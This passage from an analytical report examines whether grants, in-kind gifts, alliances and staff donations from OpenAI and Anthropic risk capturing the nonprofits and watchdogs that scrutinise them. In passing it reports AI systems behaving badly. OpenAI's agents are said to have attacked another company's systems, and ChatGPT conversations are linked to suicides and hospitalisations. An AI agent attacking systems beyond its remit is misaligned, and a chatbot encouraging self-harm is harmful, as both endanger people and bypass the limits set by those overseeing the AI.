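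There is a fair case for the commission itself, because the test might have been much smaller without a developer's money. Epoch had approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay, and a commenter estimated the cost at between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they start work. It also publishes a dated list of grants, which includes $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

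### Free staff and software

Anthropic's Claude Corps has a budget of $150 million. If 400 hosts each received its $10,000 grant, the grants would total $4 million, less than 3% of the budget. Nearly all the value therefore comes as in-kind support or as pay and training for the program's fellows, which a charity can't put to another use as it could an unrestricted grant.

In Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2026, Keosha Varela called free tools from AI developers "incredible" for overstretched nonprofits but warned that the nonprofits may come to depend on them. If a charity redesigns its work around a free tool and trains its staff to use it, then when the free period ends it has to pay the supplier's price or bear the cost of switching.

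Suppose that a homelessness charity has built its case records around Claude, and that an equally good rival product costs $15,000 a year. If switching took $30,000 of staff time, the total cost of switching and using the rival for three years would be $75,000. Anthropic could then charge up to $25,000 a year before the charity would save money over that period by leaving. The more thoroughly the fellow has done the job, the more switching is likely to cost.

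This kind of dependence is a common problem with software, and Varela does not allege that any host charity has held back criticism of Anthropic. But a host that later has a complaint about the company may worry about losing its credits, even if Anthropic would never withdraw them. On the other hand, a fellow who automates paperwork may give the host more time to campaign.

Varela also wants nonprofits, which hold records about abuse, disability and homelessness, to have at least an equal say in how AI companies store those records and whether they can train models on them. She suggests that charities decide, before accepting a gift, how they would switch suppliers, and that the companies subsidise permanent jobs for the fellows so that their knowledge stays with the hosts.

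She also proposes that companies give nonprofits shares, so that the nonprofits benefit from AI's growth. This would help their finances, but it would give likely critics another reason to hold back, because a watchdog that owned Anthropic shares would lose money whenever its criticism hurt the company.

### What others can use without the donor

A gift gives a company less influence over its critics if the work it supported stays useful after the company withdraws. Moore and colleagues published their code and the main set of conversations, so a critic who has never dealt with OpenAI can run the same test on its next model. They withheld the longer conversations, which included some of the worst behaviour, because they could not reliably remove personal details. Anyone repeating the test on ChatGPT's models still needs OpenAI's service.

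Baines and colleagues ran their experiments on models that anyone can download, Google's Gemma models and the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air, which they could retrain as they liked. Google had helped these researchers without choosing them, which removes most of the opportunity for influence. But researchers can learn little from downloadable models about how companies train their best closed ones.

FrontierMath is less open because Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to give the commissioned problems to anyone else. Epoch can still test every company's models with it, and the public benefits from the scores. Claude Corps will leave its host organisations with skills and perhaps better record-keeping, which could outlast the free credits if the hosts can use them with another company's model.

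A gift that everyone can use may still lack the information critics most need. If OpenAI paid for public datasets on how people describe their distress, researchers could use them to build safer chatbots, but nobody outside the company would know how many ChatGPT users come to harm.

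## OpenAI's grants and alliances during and after its restructuring

OpenAI pays some researchers to study AI, but its community grants have gone mainly to groups that do other work, such as orchestras, legal aid offices and local newsrooms. The company promised this money in July 2025, during a dispute with dozens of nonprofits over OpenAI's legal structure. At least one of those nonprofits later received a grant, and at least one other was subpoenaed.

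### The petition and the commission

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a for-profit subsidiary. After the board briefly fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in late 2023, the company explored new structures that could have weakened or ended the nonprofit's control. Foundations, civil rights groups and labour advocates responded by forming Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition that now has more than 60 members, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

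The coalition's model was the conversion of nonprofit health insurers in California in the 1990s, which could become ordinary companies only after setting aside their charitable assets for the public. Those deals created independent foundations such as the California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation. Richard Tate, who runs the latter, signed the coalition's petition and compared OpenAI's restructuring with those conversions in the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. Many coalition members also had a stake in the result, since an independent foundation holding OpenAI's assets would have been a large new source of grants.

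The coalition first made its case in a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets*, Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity, a coalition leader, warned that failing to hold OpenAI to account would set a harmful precedent for all nonprofits. On 9 April 2025 the coalition filed a formal petition, which obliged Bonta to respond. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) reported that the coalition asked Bonta to take legal action to make OpenAI account for its charitable assets before restructuring further.

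Six days later OpenAI named the members of a new commission to advise it on its charitable work. They included Dolores Huerta, a celebrated labour organiser, and Robert Ross, who had led the California Endowment. Fortune's *OpenAI taps high profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025) noted that the company then needed support for its plan to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI said the commission was partly meant to signal that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere". The six-day gap proves little by itself, because the coalition had been pressing Bonta before the petition and OpenAI had formed the commission before naming its members.

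The company was less accommodating to the petitioners. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), dated 15 May, OpenAI told Bonta that it valued the work of civic leaders but that their petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and planned changes.

The commission held forums across California and, by OpenAI's count, heard from more than 500 people and 100 organisations. In *Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence*, Huerta, Lozano and colleagues (2025) urged the company to strengthen the nonprofit's independence and its commitment to safety and accountability. They also called for a clearer separation between charitable and commercial aims and, Newsday reported, for the nonprofit to keep control of the business. The recommendations were not binding, and the commission disbanded after OpenAI's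 board thanked its members and described their findings as independent.

The commission resembles Selznick's formal co-optation, since OpenAI chose its members, set its task and decided which advice to take. OpenAI quickly adopted the recommendation to spend $50 million on community groups, a much smaller concession than giving up control of the foundation's board. But the nonprofit kept formal control of the company when the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the restructuring in October 2025. The commission, the coalition and the regulators had all pushed for a stronger nonprofit, so it is hard to tell whose pressure worked.

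Ross also spoke out against OpenAI after serving on the commission. In January 2026 he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that there was an "epic struggle between mission and profit" inside OpenAI, and he criticised its subpoenas to nonprofits. But he had already retired from the California Endowment and the commission no longer existed, so he had less to lose than the head of a small charity.

### Subpoenas to critics

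The subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify, came out of OpenAI's legal fight with Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder who sued it for abandoning its charitable mission. By 15 October 2025, at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI had received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* lists six of them, including the Future of Life Institute; Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation; and the San Francisco Foundation, which helped lead Eyes on OpenAI.

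Explaining the subpoenas on X, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company found it suspicious that several organisations had opposed its restructuring after Musk sued. Encode had also filed a brief supporting Musk's case. Kwon wrote that this "raised transparency questions about who was funding them and whether there was any coordination". *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that the subpoenas asked for communications concerning Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. OpenAI also asked Encode about its support for SB 53, a Californian law that requires large AI companies to report on safety.

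The recipients saw the subpoenas as intimidation. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, described a sheriff's deputy arriving at his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. In an account that thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin says that Musk has no involvement with Encode and that OpenAI used the lawsuit as a pretext. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation noted that the foundation received its subpoena after leading the petition to Bonta. In *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, Johnston, the head of a small watchdog called the Midas Project, suggested that the subpoena might have made the group impossible to insure, which could restrict its speech as effectively as a threat.

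Kwon's explanation is reasonable for part of what OpenAI requested. A company has a legitimate interest in knowing whether a rival that is suing it also funds its other opponents, and Encode had entered the case voluntarily. It is harder to see why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about SB 53, a bill that OpenAI's policy staff had lobbied against. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk.

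Whatever OpenAI intended, some critics became more careful. Many nonprofit leaders whom Zeff contacted that week would speak only anonymously because they feared retaliation against their groups. This reduced open criticism, but it is not opposition capture as defined here, since a subpoena is neither funding nor a favour. Subpoenas could still affect how grants influence nonprofits, because a director who sees OpenAI's lawyers subpoena one member of a coalition while its foundation funds another may interpret the two as a penalty and a reward, even if different people at OpenAI made the decisions for unrelated reasons.

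### The grants and their terms

OpenAI opened applications for the People-First AI Fund on 8 September 2025 and closed them a month later, a week before NBC's report on the subpoenas. Nearly 3,000 organisations applied. The fund distributed its first $50 million in two parts, and a second $50 million followed in October 2026.

| Round | Money | Recipients | Average grant | Main purposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
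| December 2025 | $40.5 million | 208 | About $195,000 | AI literacy, community innovation, economic opportunity |
| First half of 2026 | $9.5 million | 6 | About $1.6 million | AI in health care, training for local journalists |
| October 2026 | $50 million | 163 | About $307,000 | Support services, arts and culture, local journalism |

The grants in the December round were unrestricted. OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* (2025) told applicants that they did not have to be using AI. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says that recipients in the latest round may choose any AI tool or none. Community foundations and others that pass the money on must accept separate terms and do not get unrestricted grants. The conditions are generous for everyone else. A charity that dislikes ChatGPT can buy a competitor's product, which it could not do with Claude Corps credits.

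A grant without conditions can still come from a selective process. In *Committing to communities* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation asks applicants to show a "genuine interest" in learning about AI, experimenting with it or applying it. A group that wants its town to reject AI in public services could have such an interest, but it would probably find the application harder to write than a library planning a chatbot would. The rules also exclude think tanks and research centres inside larger institutions, and organisations with budgets below $500,000, which rules out many small watchdogs. These limits can be explained by the fund's focus on established community groups, but they also mean that few of OpenAI's most persistent critics could have applied.

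The journalism grants connect the fund to likely critics of OpenAI. One recipient, the Colorado News Collaborative, connects 200 local news organisations and is coordinating an AI learning network for them. Another, Honolulu Civil Beat, uses AI to make legislative records easier to search. Both projects could help reporters investigate powerful institutions. But local newsrooms also cover data centres, school contracts and state AI laws, so some will now report on a company whose foundation supports them or their partners.

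The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025), an Associated Press report, says that outside advisers reviewed the first applications and that the foundation's board made the final decisions. Few recipients specialised in technology. Three Rivers Young People's Orchestras in Pittsburgh received $90,000, a tenth of its annual budget, and proposed to look into an app that would match a conductor's comments to recordings of rehearsals. It is difficult to see what criticism of OpenAI this grant could have prevented, although it may have earned OpenAI some goodwill.

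PICO California, which organises religious congregations and communities around the state, belonged to Eyes on OpenAI when the foundation selected it for a $450,000 grant, more than twice the round's average. Because the fund accepted only groups with budgets under $10 million, the grant must have equalled at least 4.5% of a year's spending. Joseph Tomás McKellar, PICO's executive director, said that the application was fairly light and that the grant carried no limits on advocacy beyond those the law places on all such charities. He added that PICO would stay active in the coalition and keep urging the foundation to give more.

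McKellar's account is good evidence against an explicit bargain but weaker evidence against self-censorship, partly because he was describing plans soon after the award. The demand he mentioned, for more grants, also carries little risk for a grantee, and the funder may even welcome it as proof of need. PICO would risk more by demanding that the foundation replace its directors or that Bonta reopen his agreement with the company.

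The coalition as a whole has kept making such demands. Russell reported in The Sacramento Bee that it asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, a chip company, as an example of self-dealing by OpenAI's leaders. In a 2026 press release from Eyes on OpenAI, Teri Olle of Economic Security California, another member, accused the company of "blatant disregard for its nonprofit status". A grant to one of more than 60 members therefore did not quiet the coalition, but it is unclear from the coalition's statements whether PICO now plays a smaller part.

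The foundation says that only a small number of the 2026 recipients were returning grantees. If renewals are rare, a group has less reason to stay quiet in the hope of one. But the foundation also promises to expand its giving far beyond this fund, so a former grantee may still see it as the largest potential donor it will ever have.

### Objections to the size, the boards and the timing

Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called the first grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money" for OpenAI. The $50 million is about 0.04% of the OpenAI Foundation's paper value of $130 billion. A private foundation of that size would normally have to pay out 5% of its assets a year, or $6.5 billion. The OpenAI Foundation has no minimum payout because, despite its name, it is legally a public charity.

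The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) presents the second $50 million as part of the foundation's pledge of at least $1 billion. Comparing the foundation with ordinary endowments is also somewhat unfair, because most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares. Still, a foundation can sell shares or borrow against them, and Eyes on OpenAI wants the OpenAI Foundation to diversify in case AI valuations collapse.

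Howard's complaint is in tension with the charge of opposition capture, because grants too small to matter should not buy much silence. The two can both be true only because the $90,000 that was trivial for OpenAI was a tenth of the orchestra's budget.

The overlap between the two boards gives critics a stronger argument. In January 2026, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Bell described the two organisations as tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles", and Catherine Bracy of the nonprofit TechEquity called the foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program". The foundation's board makes the final decisions on community grants, so a critic of OpenAI who applies for one is mostly asking the company's own directors for money.

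Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, has defended the close connection by arguing that commercial success increases the value of the foundation's stake and so pays for its philanthropy. That is a reason for the foundation to own shares, but not for the same people to govern both bodies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark controls large drug companies and funds research from their profits, yet has a fully independent board.

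OpenAI's agreement with Bonta required the foundation to add, within a year, a director who did not sit on the company's board. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which critics published on the agreement's first anniversary, counts only two such directors out of 11 and calls this the bare minimum. It treats the appointment as a public relations move because it came soon after OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems. But the agreement required an appointment by late October anyway, and a specialist in AI safety is closer to what the critics had requested than another banker would have been.

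The fund closed to applicants on 8 October 2025, OpenAI signed its agreement with Bonta on 27 October, and the foundation announced the grants in December. Nearly 3,000 nonprofits were waiting for an answer while regulators finished deciding the company's future, and any that considered publicly opposing the restructuring had a reason to hesitate. About 13 in 14 eventually received nothing, so the hope of a grant could have influenced far more groups than the grants themselves did. There is no evidence that this hope changed anyone's conduct, and a youth club with no previous interest in corporate law was unlikely to write to Bonta in any case.

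### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

OpenAI's next alliance in California was for a campaign on chatbots and children. Its partner, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families and campaigns on child safety, had long been an opponent of the company. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a bill the nonprofit co-sponsored in 2025. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, each side proposed its own ballot measure.

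| Proposal | What it would do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media's bill, 2025 | Keep chatbots from minors unless companies could prevent sexual conversations and encouragement of self-harm | Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 |
| Common Sense Media's ballot measure | Ban minors from chatbots capable of sexual talk, and ban smartphones in schools | Merged in January 2026 |
| OpenAI's ballot measure | Largely repeat an existing law on suicidal users and reminders that a chatbot is not human | Merged in January 2026 |
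| The joint measure, called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act | Require age estimates and independent safety audits, and limit advertising and emotional manipulation | Its backers turned to the legislature instead |
| Senate Bill 1119 | Require risk assessments and, in some cases, alerts to parents about threats of self-harm | Newsom signed it in September 2026 |

CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026) explains that each of the two ballot measures stated that the one with more votes would prevail. Common Sense Media therefore risked losing everything to a weaker proposal backed by a much richer opponent. When the measures were merged, it gave up its proposed bans on school smartphones and on minors' use of chatbots capable of sexual talk. OpenAI in turn accepted audits and advertising limits that went well beyond its original proposal.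 Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the joint measure itself.

Two other groups, which had sponsored earlier technology bills, said the compromise would shield companies from accountability, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. EPIC (2026), the privacy group, joined a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure. It objected that the protections were too narrow, that families would find it harder to sue and that a company responsible for harm should not write its own rules. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT.

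The campaign gathered support through the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, reported on 1 April 2026 that OpenAI funded the coalition entirely. Zukas (2026), in *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit*, gives the fullest summary of that investigation, though he writes for a company that sells privacy software and is openly hostile to OpenAI. Three of OpenAI's lawyers formed the political committee behind the coalition on 8 January, the day the partners filed their joint measure. OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the measure, but Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* notes that it is unclear how much of this reached the coalition.

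In February the coalition's public affairs firms emailed child safety groups about an initiative "sponsored by Common Sense". The description was accurate but left out OpenAI, whose name appeared only in the small print of an attached flyer, where the law required it. In March, after the partners had set the ballot measure aside, the firms asked for endorsements of general principles on child safety and no longer included the disclosure. The coalition's website did not mention OpenAI on its home page or in its list of members.

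Two of the 14 organisations on that list resigned after learning that OpenAI was funding the coalition, and a third heard about OpenAI's role only when the Standard called. One nonprofit leader described the emails as "pretty misleading". The emails named legislators' offices as collaborators, but those legislators told the Standard that they had not discussed any bill with the coalition. Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* reports that Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay discovered OpenAI's involvement before joining and declined. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* summarises a television report that described OpenAI as "joining forces with" the coalition, which could mislead people into thinking the coalition already existed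 independently.

In a joint statement to the Standard, coalition members and an OpenAI executive said they were fighting for the country's strongest law on AI and child safety, according to *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge*. OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions. Its stated aim may well have been sincere, but that doesn't justify hiding the sponsor from groups whose names the campaign wanted to use.

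Zukas and Gizmodo also suspect that Altman stood to profit, because he has a leading role in another company that sells age verification. OpenAI should have disclosed that interest to potential supporters. His possible profit is less convincing as an explanation for the whole campaign, since OpenAI had its own pressing reasons to want a settled law and began estimating ChatGPT users' ages with its own software in January 2026.

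### Recruiting allies and quieting critics

Tom Lyon, who studies corporate political influence at the University of Michigan, told the Standard that the coalition's website fitted the classic definition of astroturfing, disguising a company's campaign as a grassroots movement. Astroturfing differs from opposition capture in that it creates apparent supporters rather than removing real opponents. The groups on the coalition's list complained that OpenAI's involvement had been concealed, and the reports do not describe OpenAI paying them. They could agree with the principles they endorsed, which the Standard called vague but fairly uncontroversial, and still object to having unknowingly helped OpenAI.

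Recruiting allies can nevertheless make later criticism harder. Suppose a children's charity endorses age checks in principle, and a bill then combines them with limits on lawsuits. If the charity opposes the bill, the bill's backers can quote the endorsement against the charity, which may decide that the argument isn't worth the trouble. Disclosure worked well against this danger, at least for the two members that resigned and for Fairplay, because each could act as soon as it knew who the sponsor was.

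The alliance with Common Sense Media comes closer to opposition capture. Common Sense Media, an experienced critic, dropped two of its demands and campaigned beside a company it had recently opposed, and OpenAI promised to pay for that campaign. But OpenAI's main leverage was the threat of a competing ballot measure, which is political pressure rather than a gift. A negotiator with no financial interest could have made the same concessions to win independent audits. The deal also didn't end the criticism, since EPIC and others took up the objections that Common Sense Media had stopped making.

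The law that followed makes a simple account of capture less convincing. SB 1119 is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT and whose parents are suing OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly supported the bill on the day Newsom signed it and that Raine's mother said it would save lives. Jim Steyer, Common Sense Media's founder, called the package of child safety laws the most important and comprehensive in American history, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media, AI Chatbot* (2026). His praise is little sign of capture, since Raine's mother also praised SB 1119 while suing the company.

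OpenAI did benefit from having such an ally. In its letter to Newsom about SB 1119, OpenAI described its parental controls, defended ChatGPT's memory as a safety feature for teenagers, and linked to a Common Sense Media press release. A governor is more likely to trust a company's account of its safeguards if a well-known children's charity has worked with the company.

### Two explanations for the same events

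Someone who suspects OpenAI of buying influence can point to the order of events. OpenAI faced a petition, appointed respected outsiders, promised money to the kind of organisations that had petitioned, and kept thousands of applicants waiting until regulators had decided. It then paid a member of the opposing coalition. Someone who thinks OpenAI responded to public demands can cite mostly the same events. Nonprofits asked the company to spend its charitable wealth on communities, its commission recommended a fund, and the foundation created one with few conditions and gave some of the money to a critic.

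The grant to PICO illustrates the difficulty. If the foundation had rejected every member of Eyes on OpenAI, critics could reasonably have accused it of retaliation, especially after the subpoenas. By accepting one, it invited the suspicion that it was paying to soften criticism. The second $50 million is slightly more informative because OpenAI promised it after regulators had approved the restructuring, so it was not simply paying to get that approval. But OpenAI still had reasons to want allies, including a possible share offering and repeated calls for Bonta to revisit the agreement.

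The foundation's records could narrow the possibilities by showing how many coalition members applied, how the outside advisers ranked them and whether the board changed those rankings. If the advisers scored PICO highly without considering its place in the coalition, its grant would be poor evidence of an attempt to buy influence. If directors raised its ranking because of its place in the coalition, the charge would be much stronger, even if PICO never softened its criticism.

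## Anthropic's wealth and the AI safety nonprofits

The OpenAI Foundation's board makes the final decision on its community grants, so critics know whom to question. Most of the charitable money that Anthropic's success is creating belongs instead to the company's seven founders, thousands of its employees and a couple who invested early, so no single body will control it. These donors can give to any charity they like, and some will probably choose groups that test Anthropic's models, study its conduct or campaign for laws to restrict the company. Those groups could therefore come to depend on money from Anthropic's success without applying to the company for a grant.

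### Ties through effective altruism

Many of the likely donors and recipients have links to effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where evidence and calculation suggest their money will do the most good. AI safety is one of its main causes. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders. It also reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined.

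Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was the 43rd person to join Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least 10% of their income to charity. He joined in 2010 as a student, according to the Turkish newspaper Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026). More than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have made the same promise, according to the Swedish outlet Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, which cites the Financial Times. That is equal to about 1% of the company's workforce, which KSL puts at 5,300, but the signatories include three of the seven founders, who own far more stock than an ordinary employee.

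The oldest financial tie is through Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* gives Forbes' estimates of the Anthropic shares they transferred to an unnamed nonprofit. Forbes valued the shares at $500 million in November 2025 and later estimated that they made up as much as 0.8% of the company, which could have been worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation.

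Moskovitz says the shares are "entirely in our foundation". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, says they did not go to Coefficient. The couple's best-known foundation, Good Ventures, is legally separate from Coefficient but supplies much of its money. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing lists $10.1 billion in assets but doesn't name its private holdings, so outsiders can't tell whether the Anthropic shares are among them.

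Who holds the shares matters because they could tie a grantmaker's budget to Anthropic's share price. If a foundation held $7 billion in Anthropic shares and $10 billion in other assets, a halving of the share price would reduce its endowment by about a fifth. The foundation would survive, but it would probably have to cut some grants. Its staff would know that a scandal at Anthropic could shrink their budget, even if none of them owned shares. The foundation could reduce this conflict of interest by selling the shares and buying other assets.

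### Matching and the advisers

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its matching programme, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). If the match goes to the charity the employee chooses, a longer-serving employee's gift of 1,000 shares becomes 4,000, with Anthropic giving the other 3,000. A watchdog that refuses Anthropic's money but accepts gifts from its staff would have to decide whether to treat the matched gift as the company's or the employee's.

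Matching also gives some employees more influence than others. Estimates of staff pledges and company matching reported by UA.News imply that longer-serving employees made about two-thirds of the pledges by value. Takvim describes the earliest employees as influenced by effective altruism. The programme therefore adds most to the gifts of the employees likely to be closest to that movement, although Anthropic may have wanted only to reward long service.

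Newly rich employees have little time to study charities, so many will probably rely on advisers. In November 2025 Coefficient reorganised its work into separate funds that outside donors can join, and it now invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project similarly help donors make large gifts to AI safety. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told the Associated Press that knowing these advisers may matter more than knowing Anthropic's staff.

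Shared advice can make many donors behave like a few. If 1,000 donors each had an independent 5% chance of supporting a campaign to halt Anthropic's training of new models, the campaign would have about 50 supporters on average. If they all followed one of three advisers, and each adviser had an independent 5% chance of recommending the campaign, it would have an 86% chance of receiving nothing. This could happen even if no adviser favoured Anthropic.

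OpenAI's staff can also donate shares to charity. Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) reports that the company reopened this option to current and former employees in November 2025, after earlier rounds in 2021 and 2022. Those gifts could create the same conflicts if they went to groups that scrutinise OpenAI. Anthropic's staff attract more attention because the company matches donations and they have closer ties to AI safety groups.

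### Gifts made and gifts expected

Anthropic expects about a fifth of its stock to go to public benefit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026), but charities have received very little of it so far.

| Money | What has happened | What could still stop or delay its use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action | The company gave $20 million in February 2026 and $20 million in July | Nothing, apart from the limits on electoral use |
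| Moskovitz and Tuna's shares | They moved the shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 | The nonprofit has to sell shares before it can spend the money |
| Staff share sale, February 2026 | Current and former staff could sell up to $6 billion of shares | Sellers could keep the money |
| Staff pledges | Anthropic reserved more than 550 million shares to meet its obligations on pledges made before 30 September | Many staff cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
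| Founders' pledges | All seven promised 80% of their equity | The promises are not legally binding |

The promises have also lost some of their value. By the Tuesday after Anthropic's listing, its shares had fallen below the offer price, according to Dagens PS.

Takvim reports that some employees have already invited charity representatives to Anthropic's San Francisco offices while planning their giving. As with OpenAI's community grants, the hope of money could make nonprofits cautious before they receive any.

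Charities in this field have been hurt before by counting on promised money. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised large grants to groups linked to effective altruism before his company collapsed in 2022. Some groups lost money they had planned around, and others faced demands to return grants. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project at the biosecurity group SecureBio, told Transformer that this shouldn't happen with Anthropic employees' gifts, because the donors earned their shares legitimately. The shares could still lose value before they are sold.

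Kaufman also argued in December 2025 that if a lot of Anthropic money was coming, his own donations would do more good before it arrived. This makes sense for a single donor, but if many independent donors gave early and then moved to other causes, AI safety groups would depend more on Anthropic's staff than one would expect from the size of the staff's gifts alone.

### The feedback-loop argument

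Some effective altruists fear that this money will flow back to their own movement. In a version of the argument that circulated among them in early 2026, the movement made AI safety a leading cause, and some of its members then joined AI companies. The companies' success made those employees rich, and they will now give to organisations the movement built, including some that evaluate and oversee the companies. Nobody designed this arrangement, and everyone involved may be sincere.

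The loop could favour Anthropic without donors conspiring. Employees who learn about AI risk from their colleagues and take advice from people in the same circle will tend to find the same groups convincing. As donors, they may value a group whose research makes Claude safer and think one that wants Anthropic to stop is mistaken.

Donors can check their judgement of a malaria charity against the number of lives saved. The AI catastrophes that a grant prevented are much harder to count, so AI safety donors rely more on expert opinion. Many of these experts work for AI companies or for the groups that need the money.

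Karnofsky has acknowledged part of this problem. He led the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous models. The revised policy recommends that independent bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic review developers' safety claims. Karnofsky then wrote that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do these reviews, according to Transformer. A rule against financial interests will not achieve much if it covers shares and contracts but not donations that fund reviewers' salaries.

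People who make the feedback-loop argument would call a group captured once its funding makes it less able to publish a finding that threatens the funder, even if it has no such finding to publish. They compare this to a drug company paying the institute that evaluates its drugs, which is a problem even if the drugs work. This standard identifies danger early, but dependence alone does not prove opposition capture.

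The argument comes with predictions for the following five years, which makes it more useful than most accusations of this kind.

| Prediction | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Anthropic shares provide more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits | Anthropic's staff were unusually generous, and recipients still criticise the company freely |
| Groups that recommend binding limits on frontier AI grow more slowly than the field as a whole | Donors doubt that their strategy will work |
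| The evaluator METR grows more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds substantial government or other non-industry money | METR has difficulties, or its competitors have strengths, unrelated to its funding |

By its own test, the argument would be wrong if sources outside the industry provided more than half of the funding and the groups' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic. One flaw in this test is that the argument's first prediction and the funding condition could both come true, for example if Anthropic shares provided 45% of the money and non-industry sources 55%. Another is that the second condition depends on legislators as well as nonprofits, so a completely independent field could publish damning evidence and still fail the test because Congress did nothing.

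Whether the field passes the 40% mark also depends on how Coefficient's grants are counted. By a rough estimate, donations to AI safety nonprofits in 2026 total $1.6 billion, about $1.2 billion of it from Coefficient. If all of Coefficient's money counts as Anthropic money, the field was far beyond 40% before Anthropic listed its shares. If only the proceeds of selling Anthropic shares count, the proportion is probably still small. Outsiders cannot settle this while the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's shares remains unnamed.

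The prediction about binding limits is the most informative because it concerns which critics thrive, not only who funds them. A stronger version would compare groups that want similar laws but differ in how harshly they criticise Anthropic. If donors favoured the gentler groups, disagreement about whether regulation works couldn't explain the difference.

### PauseAI US and Coefficient Giving

PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI models, says this kind of selection has already happened. Its executive director, Holly Elmore, has publicly accused Coefficient of not funding the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer, which reported the accusation, has a conflict of interest because Coefficient is its main funder, and it disclosed this in the article.

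In October 2025 Coefficient acknowledged holding "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and urged other donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Its communications director, Naina Bajekal, told Semafor that its work reflects a belief that AI could greatly speed up science and economic growth but could also bring unprecedented risks. A funder with that outlook might reject a campaign to stop AI development without considering its own founders' shares.

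This is a reasonable explanation, but it doesn't disprove Elmore's. People who believe that a careful company should build advanced AI are more likely to invest in Anthropic and less likely to fund PauseAI US, but the investment then gives them a reason not to change their minds. Coefficient's internal assessments could help distinguish the two explanations, especially if they showed how it treated similar campaigns before the Anthropic investment. If Coefficient had funded groups that wanted to halt OpenAI's work but not groups that wanted to halt Anthropic's, that would support Elmore's explanation.

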